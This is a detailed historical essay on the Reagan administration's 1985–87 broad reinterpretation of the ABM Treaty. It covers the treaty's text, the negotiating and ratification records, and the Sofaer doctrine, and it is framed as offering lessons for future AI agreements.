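# The ABM Treaty reinterpretation dispute of 1985–87 and its lessons for AI agreements

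## The 1972 treaty, missile defence and the new reading of October 1985

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it stayed in force until the United States withdrew in June 2002. Until 1985 American officials told Congress and their allies that the treaty banned testing any such defence in space. In October 1985 Ronald Reagan's administration announced that the ban did not cover new kinds of weapon, such as lasers and particle beams, which the United States was then developing. For the next two years officials, senators and Soviet leaders argued over what the treaty meant and who had the authority to decide. Anyone drafting an AI agreement will face the same two questions, because the technology will keep changing.

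### Why two nuclear powers limited their defences

An ABM system is meant to stop long-range ballistic missiles, or their warheads, in flight. In 1972 such a system used radars to track the warhead and a ground-launched rocket to destroy it.

The superpowers had reason to sign away this sort of protection because each kept the other from attacking by being able to hit back after a first strike. If one side builds a missile defence, the other can no longer count on its retaliation getting through, because its planners have to assume that the defence will work. The cheap response is to add warheads. Both governments had seen this happen. A rudimentary Soviet system of the 1960s was part of the reason the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union was deploying missiles of the same kind within a few years.

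Another worry was that missile defence could encourage a first strike in a crisis. A leaky shield does little against a full-scale attack, but it might stop a disorganised retaliation by a force that has already been hit. A leader with such a shield therefore has some reason to strike first, and the other side's leader, who can foresee this, has some reason to strike even earlier.

The two governments gave the first of these reasons in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), declaring that limits on defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Reaching agreement took five years. The United States proposed strict limits on defences in 1967, and the Soviet Union answered that any talks should cover offensive weapons too. By the time serious bargaining began, the two had reversed positions. According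 to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group), Moscow then wanted a deal on defences alone, while Washington insisted on at least a start on limiting offensive missiles. They signed one agreement on defences and another on offensive missiles.

### The provisions in dispute

The treaty has sixteen short articles. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, counted seven further "Agreed Statements" that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signature. Only a few of these provisions mattered in 1985.

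Each side promised in Article I not to deploy ABM systems "for a defense of the territory of its country". Article III made an exception for two local sites per side, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles.

Article II defined an ABM system as one meant "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or parts of them in flight, and "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The opening words define the system by its function, and the list names its components as of 1972. Lawyers later disputed whether the list narrows the definition or only illustrates it.

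Article V stood in the way of space weapons. In it, each side agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". This ban did not cover fixed ground-based systems, which Article IV allowed each side to develop and test at agreed ranges. To prevent either side from getting round the limits, Article VI forbade them to give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". It also required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward. American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, an accusation that came up again in October 1985.

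Agreed Statement D dealt with technology that did not yet exist. Its full text appears in briefing charts that White House staff prepared in October 1985, preserved in the CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985). If ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were created, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, "specific limitations on such systems" would be subject to discussion and agreement. The stated aim was to ensure that the parties kept their promise not to deploy anything beyond what Article III allowed.

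Discussion would take place in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body that Article XIII set up to handle compliance, ambiguous situations and possible amendments. Agreement meant amending the treaty under Article XIV, which required both parties' consent. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk. A government that thought new technology had made the treaty outdated could raise the matter in the Commission, propose an amendment, or withdraw. The Reagan administration instead announced that the text already allowed the tests it might want to conduct.

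Under the narrow interpretation (also called traditional or restrictive), Article V bans developing or testing any mobile or space-based ABM system, whatever its technology. Under the broad interpretation of 1985, that ban covers only the kinds of component known in 1972, and newer kinds fall under Agreed Statement D alone. A country may therefore develop and test the newer kinds in space, but may not deploy them until both sides agree on limits.

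| Stage | Fixed land-based, either interpretation | Mobile or space-based, narrow interpretation | Mobile or space-based, broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Development and testing | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned | Banned for 1972 kinds of component; allowed for other physical principles |
| Deployment | One site with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors; other physical principles only after agreement | Banned | Banned for 1972 kinds; other physical principles only after agreement |

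The practical difference between the two readings is in the middle row. Even there, the broad interpretation did not permit everything. Some of the weapons under study were rockets that would destroy a missile by running into it, and it was not clear that a collision counted as a new physical principle. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense and a strong supporter of the broad interpretation, warned in *Requirement for a Legal Opinion on the Place of Kinetic Energy Systems* that if these weapons did not qualify, testing them in space was illegal under both readings.

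### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983 as a research programme whose ultimate aim was to remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The Pentagon set it up formally in January 1984. Its scientists worked on sensors, lasers, particle beams, high-speed projectiles and the computing needed to run a battle in space. According to the Pentagon's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), research would run into the early 1990s, when a future president and Congress could decide whether to build anything.

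Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, wrote in his memorandum *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the planned research and testing would cost $26 billion over five years. For the first year, the Pentagon asked for $1,777 million and Congress gave it $1,400 million, a 21 per cent cut that the Pentagon called "clearly detrimental" in its report.

Every serious version of SDI put some components in space, which made Article V a problem. In the spring of 1985 the Pentagon said it would keep to research. Its report quoted a White House pamphlet from that January, which restated the Article V ban with no exception for new technology and promised only research "short of field testing of a prototype ABM system or component". That limit came from Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, who had explained it to the Senate in 1972. So the administration was publicly describing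 its programme in the terms of the narrow interpretation about six months before it rejected that interpretation as legally binding.

The restrictive reading left more room for testing than one might expect. The programme later carried out an interception in orbit, known as Delta 180. In *Broad Interpretation*, a later memorandum to the secretary of state, Nitze described the test's ground rules as falling within the restrictive reading.

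### October 1985

Many of the internal papers became public only recently. The State Department released its volume of documents on SDI on 1 August 2025, according to the volume's editor, Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*.

The new reading began in the Pentagon, in the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, then did his own study in about two and a half weeks and concluded that the broad interpretation was sound. He consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Nitze, who was by then a colleague in the administration, and he did not examine the studies by other government lawyers that supported the traditional view.

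On 4 October Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, chaired a committee meeting of senior officials to discuss the new interpretation. It is unclear whether they adopted it. Irish wrote a few months later that they had, but Nitze left the meeting believing that nobody had made a final decision. Handwritten notes exist, but the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* reports that no minutes were found.

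Two days later, on a Sunday, McFarlane said on NBC's "Meet the Press" that testing and development involving "new physical concepts", as well as research, were "approved and authorized by the treaty", and that only deployment was ruled out. This made the broad interpretation public before the president had met his advisers to decide on it.

Nitze wrote to McFarlane the next day. He thought the legal question ambiguous, and spent much of the memorandum on whether the change was worth making. The traditional interpretation, he pointed out, was enough for the whole five-year programme even if Congress paid for all of it. The new one also carried a cost that its supporters had perhaps overlooked. The American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar rested on reading the treaty as a whole, in the light of its purpose, while the Soviet defence rested on taking one Agreed Statement by itself. If Washington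 now began to read Agreed Statement D by itself, it would be adopting the Soviet method. Nitze recommended telling Congress and the allies that SDI would not grow beyond the plan in the spring report, and he kept the more permissive reading in reserve in case the Soviet Union did not come into compliance. (His labels can trip up a modern reader: in this memorandum the "broader" interpretation is mostly the one that forbids more.)

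The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to assert the new freedom at once, even though no SDI project was due to leave the research stage until the 1990s. Irish suggested that the reason was the Geneva summit in November, where Reagan was to meet the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and was under pressure to agree to limit SDI to research. If the United States had already declared that the treaty allowed testing, such a promise would be harder to extract. This is conjecture, but it fits a letter from Weinberger to Reagan, leaked just before the summit, urging him to refuse any limit on SDI based on the narrow interpretation.

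Reagan met his senior advisers on 11 October, for just under an hour. In the briefing memorandum, *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group*, McFarlane (1985) told him that the interpretation "came to light" during a recent search for the legal boundaries of SDI, and asked him for decisions on "the implementation and timing of our interpretation". This wording more or less takes the interpretation for granted. There are no minutes of this meeting either. Irish repeated press accounts of a "knock down, drag out" argument in which George Shultz, the secretary of state, hinted that he might resign. Reagan approved a compromise the same day.

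### What the directive decided

The compromise was National Security Decision Directive 192, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a secret order of about two pages. Reagan sided with the Pentagon on the law and with Shultz and Nitze on what the programme would do. He called the older American position a set of "initial and unilateral assertions" that the Soviet side had resisted at the time, and judged that "a broader interpretation of our authority is fully justified". But SDI's managers had designed the programme to fit the restrictive view, which made it somewhat slower, more expensive and less technically certain, and he would not order them to redesign it. That decision made the location of the legal boundary "moot".

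The restraint had conditions, and the first was money. It would hold only while SDI got the support it needed to carry out its "carefully crafted plan". After what Congress had done to the first year's budget, that support was not assured. The administration soon made the condition explicit. Irish cites the administration's Arms Control Impact Statement for 1986 as warning that it would resort to the broad interpretation unless Congress approved the funds it had requested.

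The other conditions concerned a later stage, when Reagan expected the research to have answered enough questions to justify going beyond the current limits. The United States would then reassess, considering its own and its allies' situation and Soviet behaviour in the meantime. It would consult the allies and "discuss and, as appropriate, negotiate with the Soviet Union". The words "as appropriate" gave the United States considerable discretion over whether to negotiate. The directive gave the Senate no role in the reassessment.

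Shultz announced the position on 14 October, in a speech in San Francisco to legislators from the NATO countries. *Address by the Honorable George P. Shultz* (1985) used much of the secret directive's language, including "fully justified" and "moot", and said that SDI would continue under a restrictive interpretation. The speech differed from the directive in two ways. Shultz said that the programme needed funding to answer its research questions, but not that the restraint itself depended on funding. He also promised to consult allies and talk to Moscow for "any SDI deployment", whereas Reagan had written of doing so earlier, when the programme was to go beyond the current restrictions. The next day's news was still reassuring, and Shultz flew on to Brussels, where he repeated to NATO foreign ministers that Washington was keeping "to a relatively narrow interpretation", as the Los Angeles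 Times put it in *Allies Urge U.S. to Make New Arms Offer*.

Until October 1985 the United States had treated the ban on testing new weapons in space as a legal duty, which it could escape only by agreement with Moscow or by withdrawing from the treaty. It now treated the ban as a policy that a president could drop, although for the time being no test changed. The same reasoning freed the Soviet Union. Irish reports that when a questioner asked Perle whether the Soviets would now be within their rights to develop and test exotic ABM weapons, he replied, "That's correct." Perle also called the American restraint temporary, and Weinberger evidently agreed. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting* describes a later discussion of deploying SDI in phases, in which Weinberger read long passages of the directive aloud to Reagan and reminded him that in October 1985 he had "set certain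 criteria for moving".

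## The legal argument over whether the treaty covered future technology

Sofaer made his case for the broad interpretation in congressional hearings, a 1986 Harvard Law Review article and three written reports. His argument depends on the definition of an ABM system in Article II. Article V bans the development and testing of space-based "ABM systems or components" without exception, so a laser in orbit escapes the ban only if it is not an ABM system or component under that definition.

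### The text

Sofaer read Article II as a technology-specific definition, under which the treaty covered only the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars listed there. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a longer version of the argument, *Weighing the Evidence*. In it, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) observed that the list includes every relevant technology of 1972, and argued that drafters who meant it only as a set of examples could easily have said so.

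The list opens with the words "currently consisting of", which makes it difficult to read as complete for all time, since "consisting of" would have been enough for that. "Currently" suggests that the contents of the list may change while the definition, a system to counter missiles, stays the same. One can still read the word as fixing the list at its 1972 state, but then it would be redundant, because the date of signature already does that.

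Sofaer had a better argument in Agreed Statement D. Article III bans every deployment that it does not expressly permit, so if "ABM systems" included lasers, Article III would already ban deploying them and Agreed Statement D would be redundant. Lawyers try to avoid reading a treaty in a way that makes one of its provisions redundant. The statement also refers to systems "created in the future", and Nitze noted in October 1985 that both governments accepted that "create" could include research, development and testing. This wording therefore seems to allow for lawful development and testing of the new devices. Holmes and Weinrod added that the drafters knew how to ban testing when they wanted to, and counted five provisions, including Agreed Statement D, that mention only deployment.

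The narrow interpretation can account for the point about creation because it allows each side to develop and test new kinds of weapon at fixed sites on land. A party may therefore create a laser bolted to the ground at a test range, but not deploy it. The opening words of Agreed Statement D refer to Article III, which is about fixed sites. The statement also calls the future devices "ABM systems" and "components", the terms Article V uses for what it bans.

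Agreed Statement D was only partly redundant. It applies to components "capable of substituting for" the old ones, which separates them from what the negotiators called adjuncts, devices that help a radar or an interceptor without replacing it. The rest of the overlap arose because the two delegations settled the statement in January and February 1972, before they finished the text of Article III in late April.

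### The order of evidence

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how to resolve disputes over a treaty's meaning. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes texts the parties agreed alongside the treaty, such as the Agreed Statements. The interpreter must also take account of subsequent practice that shows the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. The negotiating record is only a supplementary source, used to confirm the meaning reached by these methods or to determine the meaning when they leave it ambiguous or lead to an absurd result.

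The Reagan administration more or less skipped the middle step in this sequence, the study of subsequent conduct. It announced the broad interpretation based on the text and the negotiating record. In early 1987 Sofaer's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* still listed that study as unfinished, and *National Security Decision Directive 261* gave him until 30 April to finish the remaining work. That deadline fell eighteen months after Reagan had judged the broad interpretation "fully justified".

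The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may not have bound either country here. The United States had signed it but never ratified it, the Soviet Union joined only in 1986, and its rules do not apply to earlier treaties except where they restate customary law. Nitze relied instead on reciprocity when he wrote to Shultz in March 1987, arguing that the United States should not be bound by an interpretation that the Soviet Union did not accept as binding on itself. He thought this supported the State Department's phrase "fully justified", but not the Pentagon's stronger "legally correct interpretation". His argument also makes the legal question depend on what the Soviet side had in fact accepted.

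### What the Soviet negotiators accepted

The negotiating record is an American collection of cables, instructions and notes of conversations. Many of the public excerpts come from studies by Sofaer and by Senator Sam Nunn, who argued for opposite conclusions. Each had reason to choose excerpts that supported his side, so the points neither disputed are the most useful.

Sofaer was right that the Soviet side resisted limits on unknown technology. In August 1971 Nixon ordered his negotiators to seek a ban on developing, testing or deploying any mobile ABM system, whatever its technology, and a separate ban on deploying new kinds of system at fixed sites. He wanted to keep the right to test fixed lasers, on which the United States had a secret programme, and the negotiators were not to discuss which technologies he had in mind. Their draft referred to "other devices to perform the functions"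 of interceptors, launchers and radars. Soviet delegates asked how one could limit something without specifying it. But the objections in the published excerpts, which led to Agreed Statement D, concern the fixed-site ban, and the talks on the mobile ban went differently.

On 15 September 1971 Viktor Karpov, who headed the Soviet side of the working group on Article V, offered to replace the American list with the general phrase "ABM systems and their components". He said this removed the need for the words about other devices. Sidney Graybeal, his American counterpart, said the new phrase meant "any type of present or future components", and according to the American notes, Karpov agreed.

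Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant only future models of the old components, such as faster interceptors. Nitze took the same view in early 1987, when he met John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Rhinelander recalling that the working group had agreed to cover new technologies, and Nitze answering that Karpov's words were ambiguous. Nitze had reviewed the record and found no clear evidence that the Soviet side had agreed to restrict the new technologies to fixed basing. Rhinelander was relying on memory after fifteen years, and he dated the drafting of "currently" about a year too early. The notes from 1971 deserve more weight than either man's recollection, and on this point they support Rhinelander. They show Karpov explaining why the treaty didn't need a phrase about devices other than interceptors,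 launchers or radars, and faster interceptors would have been covered without that phrase because they were still interceptors.

Another working group settled Article II that December. The Americans wanted a functional definition and the Soviet side wanted a technology-specific one, probably in part to keep its air defences out of the treaty. On 20 December Raymond Garthoff, for the Americans, proposed the words "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", followed by definitions of the three components. Oleg Grinevsky asked for a connecting phrase such as "namely" or "consisting of". Garthoff reminded him that both sides recognised there could be future systems, and suggested "currently consisting of". Grinevsky returned the next day with his delegation's consent. He and a colleague confided that some members had objected strongly and that the concession had caused "a very delicate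 situation", which suggests the delegation understood that "currently" changed the meaning of the definition.

Holmes and Weinrod instead said that the United States tried to include lasers as an example in Article II and gave up when Moscow refused. That fits badly with what Nitze told Rhinelander. Nitze remembered that Garthoff had discussed future systems at length without giving examples, and only later received permission to mention lasers.

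The most damaging evidence against the broad interpretation comes from Sofaer's 1987 analysis. He conceded that, by the end of the talks, both parties believed that Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of all devices based on other physical principles. That could be true only if "ABM systems" in those articles included such devices, but the broad interpretation required the same term to exclude them in Article V.

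Nitze continued to think that the American effort had fallen short. In his March 1987 memorandum he recalled that the United States had tried to ban devices capable of substituting for the listed components. "In that, we failed," he wrote, and Agreed Statement D was the compromise. The treaty does not contain the words "other devices", but Nitze seems to have confused two efforts. The attempt to ban all substitutes, including those at fixed sites, did end in a compromise, while the notes show Karpov accepting that the mobile ban covered future components. Nitze was also the only senior American negotiator to support the broad interpretation, and he had defended the narrow one as recently as May 1985. Eight other members of the delegation, including its head, Gerard Smith, signed a letter rejecting the new reading. William Sims, the lawyer who had compiled the record for Sofaer, also rejected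 it and called the evidence for the narrow interpretation "compelling".

### Practice from 1972 to 1985

Sofaer accepted that the American position in talks with Moscow between 1973 and 1985 had been consistent with the narrow interpretation. The president's annual arms control statements to Congress from fiscal 1979 to fiscal 1985 had also reflected that interpretation. The fiscal 1985 statement applied the ban on space-based systems to "directed-energy technologies (or any other technology)".

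Soviet practice matters just as much, because practice settles a treaty's meaning only when it shows what both parties accept. Sofaer's supporters cited the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, who said in 1972 that the treaty placed no limits on "research and experimental work". But Grechko did not mention new technologies, and the treaty allowed research and fixed-site testing under either reading.

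An exchange from 1976 is more telling. During negotiations on SALT II, a treaty on offensive weapons, the American negotiator suggested using the word "currently" to make a clause cover future missile designs. Karpov, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, replied that the word suited the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration", but not a treaty that would expire. He evidently understood that "currently" made Article II cover future technology, and his remark came seven years before SDI gave the Soviets a reason to want a strict reading.

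Holmes and Weinrod objected that Soviet officials said little of substance about the treaty's terms until after Reagan's speech of March 1983, and that newspaper articles are not a proper way to make a legal declaration. Their point about timing has some force, but a detailed *Pravda* article of 4 June 1985 contradicts Sofaer's claim that Moscow began to articulate the narrow interpretation only after October 1985. In it, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, applied the functional definition in Article II to lasers and beam weapons, and concluded that Article V forbade both sides to create or test them in space. Sofaer's study of subsequent practice does not mention the article.

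This undercuts most of the argument from reciprocity. The Soviet Union was publicly describing itself as bound, and Washington could have tested its sincerity by proposing an agreed statement. American officials had a reason to avoid this. A paper for a February 1987 White House meeting, printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, recorded the view that negotiating the treaty's interpretation "could only lead to additional narrowing" of SDI's freedom. The following month Hank Cooper, an American arms control official, told colleagues that the Soviet side treated all systems and components outside Article II as prohibited, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the discussion. That position is, if anything, stricter than the American narrow interpretation.

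### Could Delta 181 fire an interceptor?

The legal argument also affected a weapon the Pentagon wanted to test. Delta 181, a space experiment planned for early 1988 as a successor to the Delta 180 interception, was designed only to test sensors. The Pentagon wanted to add a small rocket that would leave the orbiting spacecraft, home in on a target launched from Earth and destroy it by collision. Weinberger complained to Reagan that the test had originally been an interception and was now "redesigned to miss". Minutes of another meeting that winter, published by the Office of the Historian, show that one participant said without qualification that the broad interpretation allowed the interception attempt.

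Nitze consulted Sofaer and SDI's lawyers and found they had not settled the matter. His March 1987 memorandum goes through the judgments someone would have to make.

The lawyers would have to decide whether the rocket was an ABM interceptor missile. If it was, it was one of the components listed in Article II, and Article V appeared to rule out testing it from a launcher in space. If it was another kind of missile, Article VI forbade giving it the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing it "in an ABM mode".

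The Pentagon argued that the rocket's guidance system exempted it from the treaty's restrictions. The rocket would find its target by infrared and ultraviolet light, whereas the ABM interceptors of 1972 depended on radar. Nitze found it reasonable to call this another physical principle, but he saw a problem in the technology's history. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, said the United States had evaluated the technology in the early 1960s. The country also had a programme for an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty, and nobody had claimed then that the guidance exempted it. Much depended on the word "other". It could mean other than the principles understood in 1972, in which case infrared homing would not qualify. The administration took it to mean other than the principles used in the treaty's listed components.

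Because a new guidance system does not make a rocket new, the Pentagon also argued that an interceptor with one novel part was a "hybrid", and that a hybrid counted as based on other physical principles. American and Soviet officials had raised the question of hybrids in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1977 without resolving it, and the United States had chosen not to press the issue. Nitze pointed out that even if the argument worked, Article VI would still apply, because the rocket would then be a non-ABM interceptor tested against a missile target. The wording of Article VI is not limited to upgraded anti-aircraft missiles, though the Pentagon could reply that the article was meant to stop such upgrades.

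The Pentagon called the launcher a hybrid too, because it would carry a new kind of sensor. Nitze replied that the rocket needed a long-range sensor somewhere, and that putting it on the launcher was "merely a convenience".

Some officials proposed to avoid this chain of argument with a reading even broader than the broad interpretation. They argued that if any one component of a system used other physical principles, then every component did, and the main articles of the treaty applied to none of them. Nitze tested the idea on the Galosh, the interceptor missile that defended Moscow. He imagined that the Soviet Union gave the Galosh a new final guidance system and then claimed that the whole system, including its radars and launchers, was free of every limit except Agreed Statement D. On whether the United States would consider this lawful, he concluded that "common sense would suggest the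 answer must be no."

Even Sofaer had written a few weeks earlier that tests of these collision weapons would be lawful under the broad interpretation only if the administration could establish that they were not "missiles". Calling them a new technology would also have created a problem for the army, which was developing a ground-based interceptor with infrared guidance. Pentagon witnesses had told Congress that the treaty allowed 100 of these interceptors at the one permitted site. If infrared homing counted as another physical principle, Agreed Statement D barred their deployment until Moscow agreed to it.

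Even Rhinelander, who opposed the broad interpretation, told Nitze that kinetic energy could properly count as another physical principle. The classification made little difference to his position, because the narrow interpretation banned the test in space either way. But the Pentagon's whole case depended on it, and the treaty did not define a component based on new technology.

### Negotiating a definition instead

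Nitze and Rhinelander agreed that the more important question was what counted as a component. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, had raised a similar idea with Nitze in early 1987. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for their meeting records him proposing a numerical limit for each technology. Under his proposal, either side could freely test lasers below a certain brightness. They could test brighter ones on the ground, outside a laboratory, but not in space.

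The treaty already worked this way for large radars. It limited phased-array radars whose average power multiplied by antenna area exceeded three million watt-square metres. Nitze, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, a think piece from January 1987, had proposed similar thresholds for newer devices. A laser would count as a potential ABM component above a certain power, and a mirror above a certain diameter, though he left both numbers blank. He suggested a speed threshold of three kilometres per second for weapons that destroy by collision. He would then have extended the ban in Article VI to these devices, so that neither side could test them in an ABM mode.

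Reagan's advisers considered the State Department's version, Option C, in February. Under it, the United States would promise not to withdraw from the treaty through 1996. Tests below the thresholds would be unrestricted, and the two sides would agree on constraints for tests above them. Most sensors would also be unrestricted unless a test combined them with a weapon. Weinberger did not want to haggle "over how many watts will be permitted for a laser". Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, said that Option C would have been good in 1981 but was now an unverifiable "swamp". Shultz favoured it but refused to discuss it in the meeting because he expected leaks.

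The verification objection was serious because officials had very low confidence that American intelligence could detect tests of many of these devices, and they doubted that it could measure a laser's power to better than a factor of two. They also feared that Congress would hold SDI to any thresholds the United States proposed, even if Moscow never accepted them. Nitze was still recommending the approach in March. Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists argued that a limit on mirror size, such as two metres, would be less ambiguous than the word "component", because each side could estimate the size of a mirror within an acceptable margin of error.

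By 1990 arms control analysts had proposed numerical limits that partly met the objection about precision. They measured a laser by its brightness, the power it sends into a given angle, in watts per steradian. Brightness is proportional to the laser's power and the square of the mirror's diameter, and inversely proportional to the square of the wavelength. A useful defence against missiles with some protection would need about 10²² watts per steradian, and the analysts suggested a limit of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, at least 100,000 times lower. An ideal two-megawatt laser with a four-metre mirror and a wavelength of three micrometres would reach about 3 × 10¹⁸. That is well over the limit but thousands of times too dim for a useful defence, so an error of a factor of two in measuring the laser's power would matter little. The margin was much narrower for rockets in space, where the analysts proposed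 a limit of one or two kilometres per second and SDI's planners wanted five to ten. Some analysts also favoured two thresholds, so that a test above the lower one would require notice and discussion, and only a test above the much higher one would be illegal.

Infrared sensors have no such margins. An infrared sensor could do the work of the large radars that the treaty restricted most carefully, but whether it can depends on detectors and computers that nobody can inspect from outside. Its mirror need be no larger than one used for astronomy or for tracking satellites. Option C would have left these sensors almost unlimited. The analysts wanted to keep them out of range whenever either side tested an interceptor, which for a sensor on an aircraft meant perhaps 1,000 kilometres away.

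## Who could change the treaty's meaning: the president, the Senate and the Soviet Union

Under the US Constitution, a president may ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972, by 88 votes to 2. In the hearings before that vote, officials had told senators how the treaty would apply to lasers, and their answers did not fit the broad interpretation. Even if Sofaer was right about the text, he had to show that a president could depart from what officials had told the Senate.

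### What the Senate heard in 1972

The Nixon administration sent the treaty to the Senate with a formal analysis explaining that Article II defined an ABM system "in terms of its function". On the first day of hearings, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, was asked about lasers in space that would attack missiles soon after launch. He replied in writing that the treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems but did not restrict the development of lasers for fixed, land-based ones.

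Senator Henry Jackson raised the same issue with John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Foster told him that the treaty did not ban the development of lasers on land. Jackson then said of mobile systems, "you can't do anything; you can't develop, you can't test". Foster answered that one could develop and test future systems that were "fixed and land-based". At a later hearing, Jackson and several generals discussed how to verify the limits on testing laser weapons, a discussion that would have been pointless if there were no limits. General Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, told the senators that the service chiefs had known of the restriction to fixed sites and had agreed to it.

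James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, objected that Article V would prohibit "the development and testing of a laser-type system based in space". He thought such a system might work and that the United States should be free to try it. His objection makes sense only under the narrow interpretation.

The minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made the opposing case in May 1987. They gave most weight to the officials who could be presumed to speak for the United States in making treaties, namely the president, the secretary of state and the head of the delegation. The staff found that none of them had explicitly told the Senate that new technologies could be tested only at fixed sites. That may be true, but the limit follows from the functional definition in the administration's own analysis. There is also no obvious reason to discount a prepared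 answer about weapons from the secretary of defense. The staff argued more convincingly that the Senate acts as a body, by voting, and that it had attached no interpretation to its consent in 1972.

### The Sofaer doctrine

Sofaer claimed in his early studies that the ratification record gave "fairly consistent support" to the broad interpretation, but he had left out Laird's written answer. Most of the record was public, so his critics could check it, and he had to withdraw the claim. He blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. He then called the record inconsistent and argued that, in any case, explanations given to the Senate seldom bind a president.

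Arthur Culvahouse, the White House counsel, set out the criteria most clearly in a 1988 letter. He wrote that an explanation given to the Senate would bind the president only if officials had "authoritatively communicated" and "clearly intended" it, and the Senate had "generally understood and relied upon" it in giving consent.

Some filter of this kind is reasonable, because hearings can produce hundreds of pages of answers, some careless, and the other country takes no part in the hearings. The first two criteria would deal with careless answers. Reliance is much harder to establish, because one would have to show why dozens of senators voted as they did.

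Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, objected to the doctrine's effect on later treaties. He argued that if the Senate could not rely on official explanations, it would have to write every important one into its resolution of consent, and "treaties so laden would sink under their own weight." Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of the constitutional law of foreign relations, told a joint hearing of two Senate committees that a president can make only the treaty the Senate thought it was consenting to. He also proposed a test that was easier to meet than Sofaer's, based on whether there were several statements and "general acceptance of their tenor". The 1972 record easily meets Henkin's test. It arguably meets most of Sofaer's too, since Laird's answer was official and deliberate, and both Jackson and Buckley understood the point.

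The administration also tried to keep the negotiating record from the Senate. Sofaer cited George Washington's refusal to give Congress the papers of the Jay Treaty, a 1790s agreement with Britain. But as Sofaer had explained in his own book on the subject, Washington let the Senate see the papers and withheld them only from the House of Representatives, which has no part in making treaties. In an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times (1986), Alton Frye wrote that senators from both parties had spent months extracting the ABM records from the executive.

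### The meeting of 3 February 1987

Much of this argument was public. The minutes published by the Office of the Historian show what Reagan and his advisers said in private, although the notetaker cautioned that they are not verbatim.

Weinberger wanted to deploy SDI in phases, perhaps starting in 1993, and asked Reagan to restructure the programme immediately under the broad interpretation. He thought there might be no need to announce the change. Shultz agreed that the programme would eventually need the broad interpretation, but he supported Sofaer's plan for five or six months of legal work and consultation with Congress and the allies. "Nothing will be gained by an announcement or reprogramming if Congress cuts SDI funds," he warned. He acknowledged that Laird had described the treaty in narrow terms. Weinberger replied, wrongly, that Laird had been talking about traditional technologies.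 Laird's answer had named lasers.

Staff had also discovered that in May 1985 the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission had explained to the Soviet side how the treaty applied to new technologies, in terms that could badly damage the administration's case. The commissioner's remarks were subsequent practice, but nobody had finished reviewing the Commission's records before Reagan endorsed the broad interpretation. Weinberger dismissed the remarks as "loose conversation" and suggested that the commissioner should retire.

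After Shultz left for a hearing in Congress, Reagan asked whether he could restructure the programme without announcing it. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" he said. Frank Carlucci, his new national security adviser, reminded him of the commitments in his October 1985 directive. Reagan asked what it said, read long passages aloud and concluded that it let him do as he had suggested. Carlucci then warned that Congress could cut the money if the administration surprised it. Adelman agreed that they should not ambush Congress. Even Weinberger accepted that Reagan had to tell Congress, though he did not need its permission.

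Reagan gave way, and Carlucci summed up the agreement as a move to the broad interpretation "when the correct foundation is laid". The administration held back that afternoon because of the annual budget. According to the minutes, nobody at the meeting argued that the Constitution required the Senate's consent, and Weinberger told Reagan that presidents interpret treaties and Congress cannot impose an interpretation on them.

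### Nunn's studies and Sofaer's report

Press leaks soon suggested that the administration was leaning towards wider tests. Nunn wrote to Reagan that this would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". On 11 March he published a study of the ratification record in the Congressional Record, where Laird's answer and the Jackson–Foster exchange also appeared. He then examined subsequent practice and the negotiating record, and concluded that Sofaer's analyses were all in "serious error". At one hearing Senator Patrick Leahy told Sofaer that the whole exercise was "a charade". Sofaer replied that the negotiating record raised "very substantial and real questions" about what the treaty meant. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour broadcast the exchange.

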